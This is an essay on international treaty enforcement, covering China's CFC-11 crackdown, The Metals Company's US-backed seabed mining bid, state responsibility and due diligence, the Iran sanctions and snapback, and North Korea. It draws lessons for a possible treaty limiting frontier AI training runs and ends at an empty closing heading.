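How well a treaty restrains a company depends mainly on the company's home state, which is why two recent cases turned out differently. After scientists traced emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to mine the international seabed without permission from the treaty body that governs it, and the United States is helping the company.

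### How scientists found the banned gas

CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, came to require all its parties to end production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. The gas still leaks from old foam and cooling equipment, which hold a stock that scientists call the bank. As the bank empties, the concentration in the air should fall faster.

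Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found instead that emissions had risen. Most of them worked at or with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures the gas at remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the researchers estimated that emissions rose from 54 gigagrams (thousand tonnes) a year in 2002–2012 to 67 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about a quarter.

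The slowdown could also have come from changes in the air currents that carry the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. The researchers looked for other signs of new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, so higher emissions should widen the difference in concentration between north and south. That difference had grown by half. CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases in air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii from eastern Asia.

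More detailed simulations showed that air currents might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The demolition of old buildings and accidental production in other chemical processes seemed too small to explain the rest. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern mainland China. They combined models of the winds with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to pick up polluted air from China. The region had emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant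 increase in any other region with suitable data, but there were too few stations to locate the remainder.

Such measurements can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China right after the 2018 study, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. They found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among makers of insulating foam, most of them in the areas that the atmospheric measurements later identified.

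### China's crackdown

China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Inspectors had started looking for illegal producers in 2018 and closed some, but they found far less production than the air measurements implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted an insulation company of using CFC-11 and sentenced its manager to ten months in prison.

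Emissions then fell. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates, in gigagrams a year:

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall in emissions, and nobody has identified where the rest took place. Researchers do not know exactly how fast the old bank was emptying, so emissions in 2019 may still have been up to 24 gigagrams higher than they would have been without the illegal production.

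It is uncertain how much of the fall the crackdown caused. Emissions of two other chemicals associated with making CFC-11 suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018. The first study appeared only in May 2018, but China had begun a broad campaign against polluting factories in its northern provinces in 2017, which may have shut some producers before anyone was looking for CFC-11. However, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China did not fall back to their old level until 2019, after the targeted inspections. The publicity and the inspections probably hastened a decline that had already started.

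Later measurements of related gases are mixed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, see evidence of a successful phase-out of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11. But *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Some of these emissions may have been legal, since the Protocol allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals.

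### The Montreal Protocol's procedure and trade ban

No state took China to the World Court over CFC-11. The Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, lets states accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes but does not require them to, and few have. The parties rely instead on their own non-compliance procedure, which they adopted provisionally in 1990 and in final form in 1992.

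A case can start when a party raises doubts about another party, when the treaty's secretariat raises a possible breach, or when a party reports that it will miss a limit despite its best efforts. A committee of ten parties then hears the country's explanation and looks for an amicable solution. It reports to the annual meeting of all the parties, which makes the decision. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, so no state has a veto.

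The parties both helped and pressured Russia. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties supported international funding for Russia, on condition that it reported on its progress, and restricted its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the restriction, but foreign donors helped pay to close its plants, and it stopped making CFCs in 2000.

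The parties were gentler over CFC-11. At their meeting in November 2018, they asked their scientific panels to investigate and governments to share what they knew, but they never formally found China in breach. The procedure depends heavily on the figures that countries report, and China had not reported the illegal production. Accusing China might also have made its government less willing to keep cooperating.

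China also had financial reasons to cooperate. Through the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, richer countries pay for the phase-out in developing ones. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC plants, in instalments that depended on progress. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money.

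The Protocol's trade ban deals with countries that stay outside the treaty. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits as the members. Without this rule, a country could have stayed out, made CFCs cheaply and sold them to countries that had given up production. With it, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and lost more of them as each new member joined.

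Every UN member has now joined, though the trade ban was only part of the reason. The fund also attracted developing countries, and companies were finding substitutes. The ban does nothing about a secret producer inside a member state.

Solving that problem still depends on detection, which the parties have been slow to improve. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* credits the CFC-11 discovery with making monitoring a priority. Yet when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on arrangements for new measuring stations, most of which would be in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also failed to agree on stronger licensing and measures against illegal trade. At the same meeting, they discussed another gap between reported and measured emissions, this time of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

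### When a company's act is the state's own

The atmospheric studies did not suggest that the Chinese government had ordered anyone to make CFC-11, and a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the exceptions. A company's conduct counts as the state's own if the law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them, as a private prison operator does. It also counts if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

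The World Court applies the test of control strictly. In the Nicaragua case, it held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but not for their crimes, because it did not find that the United States had effective control over the operations in which they committed abuses. Similarly, the acts of a state-owned company don't count as the state's own unless the government used its control of the company to bring them about.

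The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran shows how a state can adopt private conduct as its own. The students who took the hostages in November 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, although Iran broke its own duty by failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and declared that it would continue. The Court held that the students were agents of the state from that point.

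If a defence ministry ordered a developer to train a model, the developer might meet the test of instructions or control, but one that exceeded a treaty limit to get ahead of its competitors probably would not. Even if its government bought the model afterwards, that would probably not count as adopting the developer's conduct, because adoption requires more than approval.

The Montreal Protocol avoids this difficulty by setting national totals. Each party must ensure that its "calculated level of production" of CFCs does not exceed zero, and that level includes what private factories make, whether or not the government knows about it. A state can therefore exceed its limit without ordering any production. An AI treaty could do the same by requiring each party to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a model above a limit. That state would then be responsible for any violation, and the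 other parties would not have to prove a link between its government and the developer.

### The duty to take reasonable care

Most treaties require less than that of a state, obliging it only to take reasonable care that companies comply, which lawyers call due diligence. The idea is older than these treaties. In the Corfu Channel case, the World Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the British ships, although the Court did not find that Albania had laid them.

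The fullest account of this duty for companies comes from the law of the sea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") to be the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) manages it for the convention's members. A private company needs both a contract with the ISA and the sponsorship of a member state to explore or mine there.

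Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company, Nauru Ocean Resources, but feared it could not afford to pay for an accident. It proposed that the ISA seek legal advice on what a sponsor would owe. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, replied with a unanimous advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

The convention requires sponsors to "ensure" that companies follow its rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of conduct, not of result. A sponsor must "do the utmost" to make its company comply, but it is not automatically in breach when the company breaks the rules. It needs laws, regulations and administrative measures to control the company, and a contract with the company is not enough. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientists learn more about the dangers. Sponsors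 must also take precautions when the evidence of harm is still uncertain.

The Chamber held poor states to the same general standard as rich ones. It reasoned that companies would otherwise register in countries with weak rules, which it called "sponsoring States of convenience". It was more lenient on compensation. A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused damage. If the state took proper care and the company cannot pay, nobody has to pay for the damage. The Chamber noticed this gap and suggested that the ISA might set up a trust fund.

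By this standard, China had a fairly good defence for the period after 2018, since it carried out inspections, prosecuted offenders and improved its monitoring. Its record before then is harder to defend, because illegal use of the gas was widespread and its authorities missed or tolerated it. The standard would also protect a government whose frontier developer hid a breach from it, as long as the government had a sound licensing law and enforced it competently. That is a reasonable rule if the damage can be repaired, but it does little to reassure other states if one hidden training run could do serious harm.

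### The Metals Company turns to Washington

Nauru Ocean Resources now belongs to The Metals Company, a Vancouver firm that also owns a company sponsored by Tonga. Both subsidiaries obtained ISA contracts to explore parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie there at depths of four to six kilometres. The contracts do not allow commercial mining. The ISA's members had been negotiating rules for commercial mining for more than a decade, and by 2025 The Metals Company had lost patience.

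In March of that year it announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead, which has never joined the convention. President Trump ordered federal agencies on 24 April to speed up seabed mining permits, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied for one under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress had passed the act as a temporary arrangement until a treaty was in place. It lets American companies mine the international seabed with permission from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

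The company later combined its requests for an exploration licence and a mining permit into one application. NOAA published the application in August 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026), and soon afterwards certified it for exploration, the first certification under the act since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their complaint that NOAA had not let the public see relevant documents, including studies of the work's likely effects.

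On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported that the American government had planned since at least September to start issuing permits within months.

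Other companies have followed. In June, NOAA found the applicant Deep Sea Minerals Corp. in "substantial compliance" with its requirements. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) describes this step towards exploration as an important hurdle. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that by October the areas claimed under American law were comparable in size to those the ISA had licensed.

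American courts have been the main obstacle. Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) reports that in November the government sold its first seabed leases, off American Samoa, days after a court had ruled against the process. Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law* (2026) reported on 30 November that a federal court had halted the administration's mining plans in the Pacific, finding that regulators had broken the Endangered Species Act by not assessing the risks to endangered marine animals. It is unclear whether this ruling affects The Metals Company, which wants to mine in international waters and applied under a different law from the one that governs leases in American waters. None of these cases depends on the convention, since American judges can enforce only American law,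 as in *Medellín*.

### Whether the United States is breaking the law

James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that the United States is letting companies bypass UN protections. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that no state could authorise mining in the Area outside the convention.

The United States replies that a treaty binds only the states that join it. It considers deep seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Congress took this position in the 1980 act, where it also disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed. The company adds that the ISA's members kept delaying the mining rules, even though companies had invested in exploration because they expected the members to finish them.

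The opposing argument relies on customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from states' general practice and bind even states outside a treaty. In 1970 the UN General Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the United States voted in favour. About 170 parties have since joined the convention, and no company has mined the Area commercially outside it. But a customary rule does not bind a state that consistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States has rejected the convention's mining system since the early 1980s, so its case is respectable, though far from certain to win.

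A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because no state could sue the United States over this at the World Court or the law of the sea tribunal without American consent. The ISA could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for another advisory opinion, but that would not bind Washington. The underlying obligation is also disputed. Attribution would not be an obstacle, because NOAA is part of the American government, so a licence it issues is the state's own act.

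Members of the convention do have some influence over the company. Article 137 bars them from recognising rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the convention's rules. The company has planned to process its first nodules at a smelter in Japan, and its mining partner is Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland. Both countries are members. The ISA can penalise a contractor or end its contract for serious and persistent violations, and in July 2025 its Council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

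Canada may also have a duty to act. Article 139 makes members responsible for ensuring that companies of their nationality, or companies that their nationals effectively control, follow the convention's rules in the Area. The applicant is the American subsidiary of a Canadian company. The Chamber's 2011 opinion dealt only with sponsoring states, so it is uncertain how much Article 139 would require of Canada.

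These measures are weaker than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Article 137 contains no list of prohibited goods and no date by which customs officers must stop them, so each government has to decide for itself whether to refuse the metals. A refusal would matter less if the company could smelt and sell everything in the United States.

### How a frontier developer compares

| | CFC-11 producers and users | The Metals Company | A frontier developer |
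|---|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Many small firms, some hidden | One listed company, with others following | A few large, well-known companies |
| Home state's position | Party to the treaty, acted against the firms | Canada is a party; the United States is not, and supports the company | Depends on who joins |
| What the home state would give up | Very little | A source of strategic metals | A possible commercial and military lead |
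| Visible from outside | Yes, but only after several years | Yes, before mining begins | Data centres are, but not what they train |
| Can the harm be undone? | Slowly | Hardly, on a human timescale | Only until copies of the model spread |

A frontier developer is much more like The Metals Company than the CFC-11 plants in what its home state would give up by restraining it. China lost almost nothing by closing a few plants that made an outdated chemical, since foam makers could buy legal substitutes. In the terms Downs and his co-authors used for treaties, China's gain from a breach was close to zero, so a modest risk to its reputation and funding was enough to make it act. The American government wants the seabed's metals partly to depend less on China. Washington and Beijing have even stronger reasons to value their leading AI developers, so China's conduct over CFC-11 is a poor guide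 to how either would treat a developer that broke a limit.

However, companies sometimes support limits. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international controls in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes, and the American government became one of the Protocol's main supporters. An AI developer that could already meet a safety standard might likewise want a treaty that held its competitors to it. Developers would be more likely to support a rule about safeguards than a cap on model capabilities, because a cap would restrict the product itself.

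The seabed case also shows how easily a company can change the government it answers to. The Metals Company was first sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, then used an American subsidiary to apply under American law. A frontier developer could set up a subsidiary abroad just as quickly, but it would also have to move its computing there or rent it locally. The countries that make and host advanced chips could copy the Montreal Protocol by refusing to supply non-parties. Such a ban would work only if its members controlled something outsiders could not easily replace, and that would be difficult if the United States did not join.

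Detection matters most when the home state is willing to act. The Metals Company announced its plans to investors and filed them with a government agency, and satellites can follow a mining ship that works over one site for months. This visibility has not stopped the project. With CFC-11, by contrast, the Chinese authorities had much more reason to act once scientists had published the evidence.

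An AI treaty could not rely on the same kind of evidence, because a training run leaves no trace comparable to CFC-11. A factory that makes the gas releases some of it into the atmosphere, where it mixes worldwide, so foreign scientists could find it without entering China. A large data centre is hard to hide and uses a great deal of electricity, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The parties would therefore need access or cooperation that the scientists studying CFC-11 did not need.

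Even with that advantage, the response to CFC-11 took years. Emissions rose from about 2013, the first study came out in 2018, and emissions returned to their old level in 2019. The delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up gradually.

The harm from CFC-11 is lasting but limited. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of the gas from the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so half of what a factory released would still be there some 35 years later. Most of the illegally made gas has not escaped yet. NOAA's factsheet estimates that the bank of gas held in foam grew by 90 to 725 gigagrams, and the foam will go on leaking for decades. Still, the ozone layer should recover without substantial delay as long as production stays down.

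Seabed mining is worse in this respect. The nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, and many animals live on them. In 2023, scientists returned to a strip of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone where a machine had run in 1979, and they could still see its tracks. Some small animals had come back, but many of the larger ones that live fixed in place had not.

The damage from a frontier model can be easier to prevent than the damage in either of these cases, but only for a short time. As long as a developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) on its own computers, a government can order it to stop training and delete them. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, others can copy them easily, and no authority can recall every copy. A home state that acted within weeks could therefore undo the breach almost completely,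 but one that took as long as the parties to the Montreal Protocol would probably be too late.

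## Iran's nuclear programme: another way to the Council

The Security Council has never adopted a measure under Article 94, but it has repeatedly imposed sanctions after nuclear inspectors reported a state to it. Between 2006 and 2010 it adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which contained new sanctions. It lifted the sanctions under a 2015 deal and adopted a voting rule that let them return without any member being able to veto it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used that rule in 2025 to restore the sanctions. Russia and China do not accept the result, and as of December 2026 inspectors still cannot enter the bombed sites or account for Iran's most dangerous uranium.

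### How an inspector's finding reaches the Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires every party to accept these checks except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the others signs a safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify the declaration. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator admits.

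Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board decides by a simple majority, and no state has a veto. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can also report a state merely because the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, so a state cannot rely on shutting inspectors out to avoid a report.

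This route gives the Council independent evidence of a breach, which a request under Article 94 lacks. An IAEA report comes with specialists' measurements and a majority vote of governments. But those governments, not the inspectors, make the formal finding, and they can delay it for diplomatic reasons. The Council is also as free to do nothing as it is under Article 94.

### The 2006 report and four rounds of sanctions

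In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend the work, but Iran resumed part of it in August 2005.

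The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September but delayed reporting it to the Council. The American delegation said it wanted to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). The delay also gave Western governments time to win over Russia and China, which had abstained in September but voted in February 2006 to report Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* singled out this change as significant. In return for their votes, the Council agreed to take no action before the Board met again in March.

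The Board wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, but could only request this, because the NPT allows its parties to enrich for peaceful purposes. In July 2006 the Council turned the request into a binding demand under Chapter VII. Iran ignored it, and on 23 December the Council unanimously banned the supply of enrichment and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies involved. Three more rounds of sanctions followed. The last, in June 2010, barred sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran and created a panel of experts to report on violations. Brazil and Turkey voted against the last round, but all five permanent members supported every round.

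The Council therefore went beyond enforcing the safeguards agreement. It created a new duty to stop enriching uranium and punished Iran for breaking it. The Court could not have created that duty, because it can only apply existing obligations.

The sanctions were fairly mild because the permanent members had to agree on them. For example, Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and the December resolution allowed Russia to finish it. Iran had almost no working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by the time it made a deal. The sanctions that hurt Iran most were American and European measures against its oil exports and banks. The Council had not ordered these measures, though the European governments cited its resolutions when they adopted theirs.

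### Snapback as a voting rule

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and accept closer inspection. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, as described in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The sanctions ended in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

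Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on. The procedure, known as snapback, had three steps:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council must vote within thirty days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
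3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again when the thirty days are over.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| What the draft would do | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| What it needs to pass | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| If it fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of a veto | Protects the accused state | Restores sanctions on it |

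A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members wanted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with their vetoes, because there was no draft imposing sanctions for them to veto. They accepted this partly because the arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The returning sanctions also would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran.

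The rule strongly favoured the accuser. A notifying state had only to believe that Iran was in breach; neither the IAEA nor a court had to confirm it. Iran had no comparable remedy when President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting at the time that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

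In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant, even though it had left the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president refused to start the procedure, and the Secretary-General declined to restore the sanctions machinery while the question was open. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. Even an automatic clause depends on others accepting that the party triggering it has the right to do so.

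### Bombing and snapback in 2025

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. On 12 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, this time over nuclear material and activities it had not declared. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June. The Council had not authorised either attack. Israel said it was defending itself against an imminent nuclear threat, but Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that month that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

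The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also left inspectors without knowledge of what Iran had. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough, by the agency's own measure, for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation after the attack and has not told the agency what happened to the material.

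Britain, France and Germany offered to delay snapback if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 28 August they notified the Council of significant non-performance in a letter that Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes. If they had waited another four weeks, the snapback power would have lapsed in October before the thirty days were up.

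South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, so it had to submit the draft. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), published on the eve of the vote, notes that the text had a single operative paragraph, which would have kept the old sanctions terminated. On 19 September four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the draft failed because it lacked the required votes. The three Western permanent members voted against it, but their vetoes were not needed, so snapback would have worked the same way in a Council where nobody had a veto.

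Russia and China then proposed to extend the 2015 arrangement by six months, to allow more time for talks. They pointed out that Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September that covered all its nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. France replied that Iran had still taken no concrete step and had not revealed where the uranium was. The Council rejected the extension on 26 September, again with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Russia's delegate said afterwards that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next evening, and Iran then treated the Cairo agreement as void.

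It is hard to know what a six-month extension would have achieved. Iran had offered inspections on paper, and withdrew the offer once it had nothing to gain. Yet the European governments could not have extended the talks without giving up their only means of pressure or agreeing on a new one with Russia and China. A snapback clause with a fixed expiry date forces governments to make that choice before the date passes, even if talks are unfinished.

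### Sanctions without monitors

Russia and China argue that the notification had no legal effect, because the United States had wrecked the agreement by leaving it and the Europeans had not kept their own commitments under it. They add that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that this ended the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme. Britain answers that the resolution required only a notification by a participant, and the text supports that reading. The objection about the Europeans' conduct has more force as a matter of fairness, but paragraph 11 does not require the notifying state to have kept its own commitments. The UN Secretariat, which had not acted in 2020, treated the sanctions as restored and reinstated the list of sanctioned people and companies.

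The legal dispute has stalled appointments. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member can hold one up. Guterres proposed experts for the revived Iran panel, but the committee never approved them. In August 2026 the Council's elected members complained that a quarrel mainly over who should chair the Iran committee had left all the Council's committees without agreed leaders for eight months, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

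Two votes in 2026 show that the veto can still stop the Council's substantive decisions, but not its procedural ones. On 9 June Russia objected to holding a meeting on the Iran committee. The Council voted eleven to two to go ahead, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China could not block the meeting because the question was procedural. On 17 September the United States proposed extending the expert panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two, with the same abstentions, but this decision was substantive, so the draft failed. The American delegate claimed that the panel would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

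*UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly debated that veto on 1 October. The Assembly has had to debate every veto since 2022, but it cannot reverse one. The asset freeze and the arms embargo remain binding on every UN member. However, the Council has no independent experts to tell it who is violating these sanctions, and two permanent members say the sanctions don't exist. Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the experts meant to monitor them.

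### The second report on Iran, 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a longer war. On 10 June, during a shaky ceasefire, the IAEA's Board demanded access to the nuclear sites but did not report Iran to the Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). About a week later, Washington and Tehran signed a fourteen-point memorandum on ending the war. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), Grossi expected inspections to follow, but Iran would allow them only after a final deal. No such deal came, and in September the Board reported Iran to the Council for the second time.

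| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board votes to report Iran | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| For, against, abstaining | 27, 3, 5 | 23, 3, 8 |
| Russia and China | In favour | Against |
| Council's response | Binding demand within six months, sanctions within eleven | A meeting on 27 October |

The Arms Control Association considered action by the Council unlikely in 2026, because Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement that the report lacked a legal basis (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). At the Council's October meeting, Grossi repeated that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

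The two reports are useful to compare because they involved the same agency, accused state and legal procedure, and similar Board majorities. The clearest difference is that Russia and China had changed sides by 2026. Another is that nobody had bombed Iran in 2006, whereas in 2026 its ambassador could argue that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". The four Western powers reject this, citing Grossi's view that no technical reason prevents inspectors from visiting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). But the bombing gave Iran an excuse it did not have before, and the United States, one of the four powers now demanding inspections, took part in it.

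As of mid-November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr reactor in the previous quarter. On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks and that Iran would rebuild with its own experts (PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). Sanctions and two bombing campaigns have severely damaged Iran's programme but have not restored inspections, and the outside world knows less about Iran's uranium than it did in May 2025.

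### North Korea and the Biological Weapons Convention

North Korea armed itself despite much harsher sanctions than Iran's. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Council in 1993, after inspectors found that it had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted, but the Council only urged it to cooperate. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council voted unanimously for sanctions only after that test, when North Korea already had the bomb. By the end of 2017 the Council had cut off most of the country's exports and limited its oil imports, but North Korea had tested five more bombs. China and Russia agreed to those measures but later stopped supporting them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, though the sanctions themselves stay in place, according to Lederer's *Russian veto brings an end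 to the UN panel*. North Korea's government could hold out because it was willing to let its people suffer under the sanctions.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, but Article VI lets a party that believes another is in breach complain to the Council. The complaint must include evidence. Russia was the first state to use Article VI. In October 2022 it alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and it proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. UN disarmament officials told the Council they knew of no such weapons programme. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. It fell seven votes short, so it would have failed without any veto. The elected members had no impartial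 finding to rely on, only an accusation by a state at war with Ukraine.

### What an AI agreement could copy

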